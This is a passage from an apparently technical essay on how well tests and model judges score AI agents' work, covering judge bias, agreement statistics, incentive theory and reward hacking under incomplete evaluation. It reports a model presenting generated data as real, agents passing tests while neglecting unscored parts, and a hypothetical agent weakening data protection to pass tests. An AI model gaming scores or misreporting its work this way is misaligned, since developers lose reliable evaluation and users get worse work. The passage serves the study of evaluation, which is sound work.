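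Models also tend to favour their own work. In Alexander's experiment, models scored their own final projects about 9 points higher on average than the other six models did. Any single model's gap also reflects how leniently it grades in general. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a lenient grader, gave its own projects 23 points more than the others did, while Claude Opus 5.5, a strict one, gave its own 7 points less.

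The 9-point average is harder to explain by leniency. If a grader adds five points to every project, its own gap grows by five points, but the other six gaps shrink by five points in total, so the average stays the same. Over half of the average comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, whose gap was 37 points. In 15 of its 21 first attempts, Haiku broke the rules by presenting generated data as real. GPT-6 Sol gave Haiku's first attempts an average of 2 out of 10 for their data, and Haiku gave them 9. A model that doesn't treat invented data as a fault when writing may also miss it when grading. Some of the apparent favouritism may therefore be a failure to detect invented data, which would still inflate the scores if a developer used one model as both agent and judge.

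Using several different judges seems an obvious remedy, but different models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly:

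effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges on the panel were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

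Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. The task is also very different from judging an agent's work. But the panel was again worth about two votes when the judges chose the better of two answers to a prompt, which is closer to how developers use model judges.

The best single judge scored 71.8% on the sentence pairs, almost the same as the panel, and beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two similar sets. The average judge scored only about 67.5% on the first set, so a panel is still a sensible choice for a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. Identifying the best judge requires a reference judgement from outside the panel.

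## Human and automated scores of the same work

Developers usually check a test suite or model judge against human judgement. They have people score some of the work it has already scored, and report how often the two agree. The agreement rate is easy to misread because it also depends on how much of the work is good, how often people agree with each other, and what each scorer could see.

### Reading an agreement figure

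Suppose the lawyer passes 90 of 100 contract summaries and fails 10. Three automated checkers each agree with her on 90 of the 100.

| | Bad summaries caught, of 10 | Good summaries rejected, of 90 | Agreement with the lawyer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Checker B | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 |
| Checker C | 10 | 10 | 90% | 0.62 |

Checker A passes everything, so it would be useless as a reward. Checker C rejects every bad summary, but it also rejects a ninth of the good ones.

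Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two scorers would agree if each assigned its usual share of passes at random. Checker B and the lawyer each pass 90% of the summaries, so their chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Kappa divides their agreement above chance, 0.08, by the maximum possible agreement above chance, 0.18, which gives 0.44. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

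Kappa also depends on the share of good work. A checker that passes 90% of good work and fails 90% of bad work always has 90% raw agreement, but its kappa is 0.80 if half the work is good and only 0.59 if 90% of it is. Kappa can therefore fall during training just because the agent has improved, and kappas from two benchmarks with different pass rates are hard to compare. Reporting separately how often the checker fails good work and how often it passes bad work avoids both problems and shows whether the checker is too strict or too lenient.

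An automated checker can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, so human agreement is not strictly a ceiling, though developers often call it one. If two experts are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 68% of pass/fail verdicts (0.8² + 0.2²). A perfect checker would agree with either of them 80% of the time. A checker that agrees with them only 68% of the time therefore makes about as many mistakes as one expert.

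Agreement also rises when both scorers make the same mistake. Suppose the lawyer and the model judge both read only the summaries, not the contracts. Of 100 summaries, 50 are good, 30 contradict themselves, and 20 read well but leave out a penalty clause. Both scorers fail the 30 and pass the other 70. They agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, but 20 of the 70 passes are wrong. Having the lawyer check a random sample of the summaries against the contracts would reveal the problem.

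### Experts and a model comparing whole pieces of work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement on whole pieces of professional work. OpenAI's benchmark contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, experts from the relevant occupation received the request and its reference files and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work.

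Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, so evaluating one model took 1,980 comparisons, or at least 2,000 hours of expert time. OpenAI removed model names from the files, but the blinding was imperfect because its own models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

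To save time, OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed 70.8% of the time. If one rater chose a tie and the other had a clear preference, that counted as half an agreement. These figures leave out 12 tasks that the grader could not grade reliably, such as those that required internet access.

The five-point difference could mean that the grader makes about 45% more mistakes than an expert. If every comparison had a right answer, there were no ties and everyone's mistakes were independent, 70.8% would mean that an expert is right about 82% of the time, and 65.7% would mean that the grader is right about 74% of the time.

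Neither figure corrects for chance. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa and similar statistics less suitable for scores that include ties, although weighted versions exist. Correcting for chance could matter here because chance agreement differs between models. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the human professional's in only 12.5% of comparisons, and GPT-5's in 39.0%. If ties are ignored, two graders who chose at random at those rates would agree 78% of the time about GPT-4o and 52% of the time about GPT-5. Both kinds of agreement were highest for the weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues say this is because the weaker models' work is easier to tell from a professional's, but chance agreement may explain part of the difference.

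The grader agreed less with experts when it scored work by capable OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own output. A developer that used such a grader to train its next model would be relying on it for the kind of work it grades least reliably.

A preference also doesn't show how bad the losing work was. Other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work and most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the human version. They judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29% of ratings, and better than the human version in 23%.

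The 65.7% figure is for a grader built on a 2025 model. Singh and colleagues have since scored the public GDPval tasks by having a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, apply criteria that experts had written for each task. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon satisfied 88% of the criteria by weight. But they compared their grader with human graders only on their own benchmark, MKA, so their results don't show whether it matches the preferences of GDPval's experts any better than the older grader did.

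### Tests and project maintainers

GDPval's automated grader and its human experts assessed the same thing. In METR's study of AI-written bug fixes, however, the automated score was based on whether the code passed tests, while the human score was a decision on whether to merge it into the project.

METR had four maintainers of Python projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, review 296 fixes by five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The fixes addressed 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the 31 that had failed only to estimate how often the tests reject good work.

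The maintainers reviewed the code on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each fix. They could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, but they knew the code had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests in the fixes themselves, which favoured the agents.

Maintainers accepted 68% of 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with 34% acceptance gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. These gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' fixes passed the tests, and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of all the agents' fixes, or 33% after the adjustment.

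The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly turn down AI-written and human-written fixes equally often. If they recognised some of the human fixes from their own projects, the 68% is too high and the true gap is smaller. But inconsistent maintainers also accept some bad fixes, and dividing by 68% scales those mistakes up, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

Some of the rejected work was nearly ready. On average, the maintainers judged the human fixes, including those they rejected, to be 90% of the way to mergeable. METR therefore tried a lower bar that accepted any fix at least 80% of the way there. About 85% of the human fixes met this bar, but the agents' scores under it were still only about half their test scores.

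The mix of faulty code and poor style among the rejected fixes differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing fixes had basic functional faults. With Claude Opus 4, many failures shifted from failed tests to poorly written code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved how well the code was written. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

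METR claims only that taking benchmark scores at face value overstates how useful agents are, and it thinks better prompting could resolve many of the problems. The study covers one benchmark and one scaffold, and newer models may do better. The gap between test scores and acceptance ranged across projects from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. METR found weak evidence that acceptance is improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that led the field at release.

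The main result also assumes that maintainers would reject every fix that fails the tests. Maintainers reviewed 31 failing fixes across 27 tasks and found a valid fix for one task. METR did not choose these fixes at random, and even in a random sample, one in 27 would be compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 19%. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's harder tasks suggests that the tests may reject valid fixes more often than METR assumed, which would make the gap smaller.

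Suppose four attempts at the company's bug all pass the tests, but its developers would merge only two of them. The group then produces no training update. If a fifth attempt fails, training reinforces all four passing attempts equally, including the two the developers would reject.

### Narrow criteria, business cases and essays

Agreement is much higher on MKA, where the experts agreed with each other on 99.8% of verdicts. GPT-6 Luna graded the same 50 pieces of work three times. It could view the finished files and run code to inspect details such as spreadsheet formulas. It did not receive the source files, because each criterion stated the expected answer. It agreed with the experts on 96.2% of verdicts (kappa = 0.91).

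Singh and colleagues describe this as 96.4% of the agreement between humans. The grader still disagreed with an expert about 19 times as often as another expert did (3.8% against 0.2%). It passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts judged the work to have failed, and failed 2.1% of those that most judged it to have met. It sometimes gave credit for a correct figure that appeared somewhere in the work, although the final answer was different, and sometimes rejected an equivalent wording.

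At that error rate, the grader would misjudge nearly three of the 71 criteria in a rubric of average length. These errors have little effect on a weighted total, and the grader's totals correlated with the experts' at 0.966. A score that required the work to meet every criterion would be much less stable, which is partly why Singh and colleagues avoid using one.

The study used only one piece of work per task, so the correlation of 0.966 is across different tasks. It can't show whether the grader would rank eight attempts at one task in the same order as the experts would. Landesberg's judge was much worse at ranking answers to one prompt than its overall correlation suggested.

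Business cases leave much more to the grader's judgment. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) gave models 615 questions from business-school cases, such as whether a hospital should promote a brilliant but uncooperative doctor. A language model turned each instructor's solution into a rubric, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used it to grade the models' answers. Three people experienced in grading such cases then wrote their own rubrics and graded some of the answers before seeing the automated rubric or score.

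The automated scores correlated with the human ones at 0.54. An automated score was within ten percentage points of a human score 40% of the time, while two human scores were that close 46.7% of the time. The automated scores were also 6.4 points more lenient on average. But these figures come from only ten answers that all three people graded, and with a sample that small, a correlation of 0.54 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.9. For one answer, the three human scores ranged from 0% to 100% because each person had written a different rubric.

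Patel and colleagues also compared three model judges on all 615 questions. The judges ranked the three competing models in the same order overall, but they ranked the answers identically on only 35% of questions. The judges would be much more dependable for choosing between the models than for choosing between answers to a single question.

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, instead measured how consistently people and models rank students. Thirty college students each wrote two stories and two email replies for a Chinese exam. Two trained exam raters and seven language models scored all 120 texts. With two raters and two texts of each type, reliability was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for models.

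The models differed less in average severity than the two people did, but their scores were less reliable because they disagreed more about which students were better. On a single story, two people's scores correlated at about 0.75 and two models' at 0.54. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to o1, all well behind current ones. The reliability of 0.71 is for a random pair of them, so the best pair might have done better.

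### Why agreement differs so much

| Work | Question for the people | Question for the automated scorer | People against automated scorer | People against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MKA | Does the work meet this criterion? | The same | 96.2% agree | 99.8% agree |
| GDPval | Which piece of work is better? | The same | 65.7% agree | 70.8% agree |
| Business cases | How much of my own rubric does the answer meet? | How much of the automated rubric does it meet? | 40% within ten points | 46.7% within ten points |
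| Bug fixes | Would I merge this? | Does it pass the tests? | Roughly half of passing fixes acceptable, after adjustment | 68% of already merged fixes accepted again |

The percentages measure different things, but in the first three rows the automated scorer's agreement with people is only 4 to 7 points below people's agreement with each other, which itself varies far more from row to row. Most of the difference between these cases therefore seems to come from the question graders were asked rather than from the scorer. MKA's criteria leave graders little to decide. GDPval's experts had to weigh accuracy against layout and everything else, often when comparing two pieces of work of similar quality. The business graders first had to decide what a good answer should contain.

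The bug fixes differ in another way, because the tests measured something different from what the maintainers judged. A test suite could apply its standard perfectly and still pass code that ignores the project's conventions. Catching such code would take a different signal, such as a model judge given the conventions, rather than a more consistent test suite.

### Correcting automated scores with a human sample

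When people are too expensive to score everything, a small sample of their scores can correct the average of a large automated set:

corrected average = automated average for all the work + (human average − automated average) for the sample

Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. Prediction-powered inference, a more recent method from machine learning, builds on the same idea.

Suppose a model judge passes 85% of 2,000 contract summaries, and the lawyer reads a random 100 of them along with the contracts.

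| | Lawyer passes | Lawyer fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 68 | 16 |
| **Judge fails** | 2 | 14 |

In this sample, the judge passes 84 summaries and the lawyer passes 70, so the corrected pass rate is 85% minus 14 percentage points, or 71%. Its standard error is about 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the lawyer's 100 verdicts alone. The lawyer's verdicts remove a large bias, but adding the 2,000 automated scores to them improves precision only a little.

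How much the automated scores add depends on their correlation ρ with the human scores. If the automated scores are weighted optimally and there are very many of them, each human score is worth 1 / (1 − ρ²) human scores used alone. In the business cases, where ρ was 0.54, 100 human scores would be worth about 140. With MKA's ρ of 0.966, they would be worth about 1,500. An automated judge therefore saves a lot of human work only if it agrees closely with people.

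The sample has to be random. If the lawyer reads only the summaries that look doubtful, the correction will be too large. It also has to be recent. Suppose the judge passes 90% of the next month's summaries, and nobody takes a new sample. Subtracting the same 14 points gives 76%. But a developer could instead assume that the judge's error rates have stayed the same. In the sample, it passed 16 of the 30 bad summaries (53.3%) and failed 2 of the 70 good ones (2.9%), which gives:

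share of good work = (0.90 − 0.533) / (1 − 0.533 − 0.029) = 0.84

The two corrections differ by 8 points, and last month's sample cannot show which is right. Both also treat the lawyer's verdict as the truth, so neither corrects for anything she misses.

Subtracting 14 points from every summary's score corrects the average but doesn't improve the reward, because every advantage stays the same. A correction can improve the reward only if it differs between attempts at the same task. For example, if the sample showed that the judge overrates long summaries, the developer could subtract more from longer ones. Estimating such a correction takes more human scores than estimating one average.

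People and models can also score the same work together. In the exam study, one person and two models were more reliable than three models. For the email replies, however, one person and one model did better than one person and two models. Song and colleagues weighted all the raters equally, so adding the second model cut the person's weight from a half to a third. Giving the person a larger weight would have avoided the loss.

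### Automated scoring with human appeal

In another arrangement, the model judge scores everything and a person reviews only the contested scores. This works best when wrong rejections are the main problem and the people affected can recognise them, as a student often can with an exam answer.

Model judges usually make the opposite mistake. In the sample of 100 summaries, the judge wrongly failed 2 and wrongly passed 16. If the people responsible for the agent can appeal low scores, they might get the 2 corrected, but they have no reason to contest the 16. The director who relies on the summaries does have a reason, but may not discover a missing clause for months.

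To find those 16 wrong passes, the lawyer would also have to check some of the summaries that the judge passed. If she has time for 30 summaries, she could read all 16 that the judge failed and a random 14 of the 84 that it passed. She would expect to find only two or three of the wrong passes, but she could use them to estimate the total number. Appeals can't provide that estimate, because people choose which scores to contest.

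## Parts of the work that no score covers

The company's test suite can correctly show that the repaired order software works, but the result does not depend on whether the agent updated the manual, wrote a test for the next programmer or left the code readable. Each of these is an unmeasured dimension, a part of the work's value that does not affect the signal. Checking the verdicts more carefully would not reveal the problem, because no verdict is wrong. Whether rewarding the score harms the unscored parts depends on how they interact with the scored part, a question economists first worked out for human workers.

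### Paying for one part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines when a fixed salary is better than a bonus for the part of a job that can be measured. It begins with a dispute about teachers' pay. If a school pays for test results, its teachers may work harder on the basic skills in the test and spend less time on creative thinking, writing and speaking. Critics of such schemes argued that a fixed salary would be better.

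In a two-task version of the model, a worker puts effort t₁ into one task and t₂ into another. The work is worth B(t₁, t₂) to the employer and costs the worker C(t₁, t₂). The employer sees only a noisy measure of the first task, x = t₁ + ε, and pays a salary plus α for each unit of x. The worker then divides her effort as suits her best. The best α maximizes the value of the work, minus the worker's cost and minus the burden of an uncertain income:

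α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + r × σ₁² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

- B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task.
- C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it.
- C₁₂ is how much effort on one task adds to the burden of doing more of the other. It is positive when the tasks compete and negative when one makes the other easier.
- r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ₁² is the variance of the measurement error ε.

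The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the worker takes from the second task for each unit she adds to the first. The numerator is therefore the employer's gain on the measured task minus its loss on the unmeasured one. The denominator lowers the reward when the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk. The formula assumes the worker does some of both tasks, so she must be willing to do some of the second without a bonus.

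Suppose a human programmer fixes bugs, which the company counts, and writes documentation, which it doesn't. If she does t₁ units of bug fixing and t₂ units of documentation, her cost is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + C₁₂t₁t₂ − t₁ − t₂. The last two terms mean that she enjoys a certain amount of work. Another unit of bug fixing is worth 1 to the company.

| Relation between the tasks | C₁₂ | Value of documentation (B₂) | Best α, exact measure | Best α, noisy measure (rσ₁² = 1) |
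|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Competing | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Competing, documentation worth more | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Helping each other | −0.5 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.86 |

In the second row with an exact measure, she puts 0.67 units of effort into each task when there is no bonus. A bonus of 0.5 changes this to 1.33 for bugs and 0.33 for documentation, and a bonus of 1 makes her drop documentation. The value of her work minus her cost is 2.00 with no bonus, 2.17 with a bonus of 0.5 and 2.00 with a bonus of 1. In the third row, any bonus does more harm than good, even though the company can count bugs perfectly.

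Holmstrom and Milgrom give a more extreme case. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how much attention he pays to detail, and the job is worth nothing without that attention. If the builder can shift his attention freely between speed and detail, any bonus for speed will draw all of it to speed. A fixed fee is then best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk, as long as he will do some work without a bonus.

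Prendergast's (1999) survey of research on incentives reports that then-recent studies had found workers shifting effort towards the activities their pay depended on.

### When a score is right only on average

A measure can also respond to every job and still direct effort to the wrong ones. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that pay based on something other than the employer's real objective generally gives worse incentives than the ideal, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. How much worse depends on how the measure and the objective are related.

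For example, suppose the company awards points for bug fixes, and half of its bugs are simple and half awkward. An extra hour of work has these effects:

| | Simple bug | Awkward bug | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Value to the company | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1 |

An hour adds one point and one unit of value on average, but rewarding points can still lead a programmer to spend too much time on the wrong bugs. If the burden of working on each kind of bug is half the square of the hours spent on it, each further hour is more burdensome than the last. A programmer who works for points will then spend three times as long on simple bugs as on awkward ones, while the company wants the reverse. The best the company can do with this measure is to pay 0.6 per point, which achieves 36% of the possible value net of the programmer's burden.

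A score used as a reward should therefore respond to the same changes in behaviour as the value of the work does. A high correlation between the two across finished jobs doesn't show that this is the case.

### What carries over to trained agents

A trained agent has no income to worry about, so the argument from the worker's dislike of risk does not apply. Setting r to zero leaves α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂. The loss from divided effort is still there, and Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves say that risk aversion isn't essential to their analysis. (Noise in the scores still affects training, but for other reasons.)

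Scaling up the scores does not make the reward stronger, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the change. Its strength depends more on how long developers train on the score, how much weight they give it relative to other scores, and how strongly they penalize drift from the reference copy.

Rewarding the scored part of a task draws effort away from the unscored parts only if the parts compete for something, such as steps. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at fixing a bug, with a step limit. In four attempts it also writes documentation, and two of those run out of steps and fail. The other four attempts skip the documentation and pass. The mean score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the average advantage is −0.58 for the attempts with documentation and +0.58 for those without. Training will make the agent less likely to write documentation, although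 nobody scored it.

With a more generous limit, all eight attempts might pass, and the group would produce no update. If writing documentation helped the agent understand the code, the documented attempts might pass more often than the others, and training would then make documentation more common. These three outcomes correspond to a positive, zero and negative C₁₂. A developer can tell which applies by comparing the scores of attempts with and without the unscored part.

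Improving one part of the work can worsen another even without a step limit, because every update changes parameters that the agent also uses for other things. An unscored habit may fade simply because the reward does nothing to maintain it. The penalty for drifting from the reference copy partly protects such habits, but it also slows the changes that developers want.

One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies is easier to use with software than with people. They find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong rewards, and the hard-to-measure tasks in another, with weaker rewards. The company could train one agent to fix bugs and leave the documentation to another agent without that training. This works only if the parts can be separated. A second agent can write the manual afterwards, but it can't easily make unreadable code readable without redoing much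 of the work.

### How costly an omission can become

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask how much harm a system can do by pursuing an incomplete objective without limit. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only J of them. More of any attribute is better, and all of them draw on limited resources.

One example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the best allocation is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the system eventually raises each to 7.07 and leaves nothing for the other two, for a total of 14.1. Optimization raises the total at first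 but eventually lowers it, whichever two attributes the designers include.

More generally, if the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. That isn't necessarily a disaster, and in the example the damage stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can become arbitrarily large under two conditions:

- For any level of overall value, the possible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
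- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. For any loss that someone names, there is a minimum low enough that the system ends up at least that badly off.

The first condition holds, for example, if each attribute contributes separately to value and to resource use, adding a unit of any attribute always takes at least some fixed positive amount of resources, and the value gained from each attribute per unit of resources keeps falling towards zero.

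The second condition helps sort the company's unscored work. If an agent writes no documentation at all, which is the worst case, the next programmer loses some hours. But an agent that weakens the protection of customer data to get its tests to pass could do damage many times larger than the value of the fix. Developers should therefore consider how bad each unscored part could get as well as how much it usually matters.

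The proofs also require an objective that keeps increasing with each included attribute. A test suite doesn't meet this requirement, because once every attempt passes, the score can't rise and the updates stop. Real training runs also end, and the theorems don't establish how quickly the harm appears. They are better read as a warning about open-ended scores, such as a judge's rating of how thorough a summary is, than as a prediction about every incomplete reward.

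Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is to have the system keep the omitted attributes unchanged. Every gain on a suitably chosen objective is then a real gain, but this is hard to arrange when nobody can list the omitted attributes. The second is to revise the objective regularly so that it always includes the attributes whose improvement currently adds the most value for the resources used. Each small step is then an improvement, provided that the system wastes nothing and doesn't move too far between revisions. If the system might waste resources, the only guarantee is to switch it off at once.

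For contract summaries, regular revision would mean training briefly, having the lawyer read some whole summaries with their contracts, and, before training further, adding to the rubric whatever has become worse.

### Whether neglect is inevitable

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a stronger claim. They argue that any optimized agent will put too little effort into the parts of its work that the evaluation doesn't cover, whatever the training method. Their agent behaves as if it gave each part of the work this weight:

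- scored part: λ × rᵢ + (1 − λ) × wᵢ
- unscored part: (1 − λ) × wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the part's real value, rᵢ is its weight in the reward, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the agent's behaviour follows the score instead of what the developer wants. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among the parts, and the quality of each part depends only on the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns.

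Under these assumptions, unscored parts get less effort than they should because their weights are the lowest relative to their real value. How much this matters depends on λ. Suppose two parts are equally valuable, only one is scored, with a reward weight equal to its real value, and the quality of each part is the square root of the effort spent on it. At λ = 0.5, effort splits 80 to 20 instead of 50 to 50, which loses about 5% of the value. At λ = 0.9, it splits 99 to 1, which loses about 23%. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

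They say the result rests on four axioms that no alignment researcher should deny: quality has several dimensions, evaluation covers only some of them, agents respond to evaluation, and resources are finite. But the proof also uses the weights above and the assumption that each part depends only on the effort put into it, both of which are much easier to deny.

Agents don't always use all their effort. If an agent has steps left after the tests pass, it can write documentation without taking effort away from the fix. The theorem also compares the agent with an ideal division of the same effort, not with the same agent before training, so an agent can neglect documentation by this standard and still write better documentation than it used to. For example, if training made the agent three times as efficient, 20% of its effort would produce as much as 60% did before, which is more than the original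 50% produced.

Parts of the work can also complement each other. Writing a test may expose a bug, so a reward for working code indirectly rewards testing. Wang and Huang accept that such links weaken the effect, but maintain that some neglect remains unless every unscored part is perfectly correlated with a scored one. They don't prove this extension, and it doesn't hold for every unscored part. If testing is the agent's main way of getting code right, the agent may write more tests than is ideal and do too little of something else.

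Habits may also generalize. If an agent learns from many successful fixes that also happen to be tidy, it may become tidier in work where nobody scores tidiness. The formula excludes this effect because it assumes that the reward adds nothing to the weight of an unscored part. Careless habits could spread in the same way, so whether generalization helps has to be measured.

Wang and Huang's argument is least convincing on overall scores. They say that a judge who gives one score for a whole attempt covers only one dimension, and so leaves nearly everything uncontrolled. But coverage depends on what a score responds to, not on how many numbers the judge reports. If the one score equalled the true value of the work, an agent that maximized it would divide its effort perfectly. The overall impression that Zara's reviewers recorded, for example, reflected a problem that their nine-part checklist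 missed.

A second theorem concerns agents with many tools. If each tool and each pair of tools adds something that can go wrong, ten tools give 55 things to check and twenty give 210. A developer who adds two checks per tool would cover 36% of them with ten tools and 19% with twenty. This is a good reason to test combinations of tools, but the theorem counts even trivial interactions equally. The claim that lower coverage leads to greater harm also relies on the first theorem, which doesn't establish it. For future work, Wang and Huang propose giving the same model more tools and measuring its unscored work.

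### Working code without the rest

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 shows how much a test result can leave out. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks by hand and found none that a project could merge without further work.

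| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Problems outside the main function were about as common in passing attempts as in failing ones. With only four passing attempts, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the test result was a poor indicator of the quality of the other parts of the work. There is also no sign that the agent passed by neglecting those parts, since the failing attempts lacked them too.

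METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each passing attempt, about a third of the time the original work had taken. These estimates are rough and didn't come from the projects' own developers.

The study doesn't show that training on test results caused the omissions. METR raises that possibility, but it examined one finished model in a basic scaffold and didn't compare it with a version trained on a different reward. Both projects have unusually strict standards, and better instructions might have prevented some of the problems. Newer models may omit less, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote better code in METR's later study with project maintainers.

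### Counting output in the field

Companies that count what AI helps their programmers produce face a similar problem. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using records of their AI use. Successive generations of AI tools raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by a cumulative 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Releases per commit therefore fell by more than half. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not increase.

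Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap in these figures to the human work between writing code and releasing it, which they estimate AI can replace only to a small extent. Developers may also have started to commit smaller changes more often. The figures don't show that AI-written code is worse, but a manager who rated agents by commits would still have greatly overestimated what reached users. Rewarding an agent for commits would have given it no incentive to help with the steps that were holding up releases.

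*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a firm that told its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Automated review took over part of the work. The share of pull requests that the firm merged stayed almost flat. Reversals per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level while pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times, so reversals per pull request fell by about 22%.

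If the extra output had been mostly bad, reversals should have risen faster than this. But merging is weaker evidence of quality when fewer people review the code, and a reversal usually requires someone to notice a fault. Code that is hard to change or lacks documentation may not cause trouble for months. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) warns that tired reviewers may skim or skip reviews and let such problems accumulate. It also quotes the company StrongDM's instructions to its agents, which forbid human review of code. A company that works this way depends on its automated checks to cover everything it cares about, or on users to report what the checks leave out.

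## What random scoring errors do to training

A score can also be wrong about the parts of the work that it does cover. If the errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the work is truly good or bad, their average effect on training is easy to calculate. (Errors that the agent can learn to trigger follow different rules.)

### The share of the signal that survives

Suppose a model judge passes or fails the agent's fixes to the order software. It passes 20% of the bad fixes and fails 10% of the good ones. A good fix therefore passes 90% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. The difference between these two rates, 0.7, is J:

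J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

If r* is the true score (1 for good work and 0 for bad) and r is the score the judge gives, then on average

E[r | r*] = false-positive rate + J × r*

This gives 0.2 for a bad fix and 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 for a good one. The false-positive rate raises every attempt's expected score by the same amount, so the group baseline removes it:

E[r − group average] = J × (r* − true group average)

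Before any division by the standard deviation, each attempt's advantage therefore averages J times what a perfect judge would give it. If J is above zero, training moves in the right direction but more slowly. If J is zero, good and bad work pass equally often, so the updates have no direction on average. If J is below zero, bad work passes more often than good, and training makes the agent worse.

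Suppose the agent's fixes succeed 60% of the time when it reproduces the bug first and 40% of the time when it doesn't. The judge passes 62% of the attempts that reproduce the bug first (0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6) and 48% of the others. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 14, but each result varies by chance about as much as before. The gap would be twice its standard error after about 48 attempts of each kind with perfect scoring, and after about 99 with this judge. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as 1/J², so a J of 0.5 requires about four times as many as perfect scoring.

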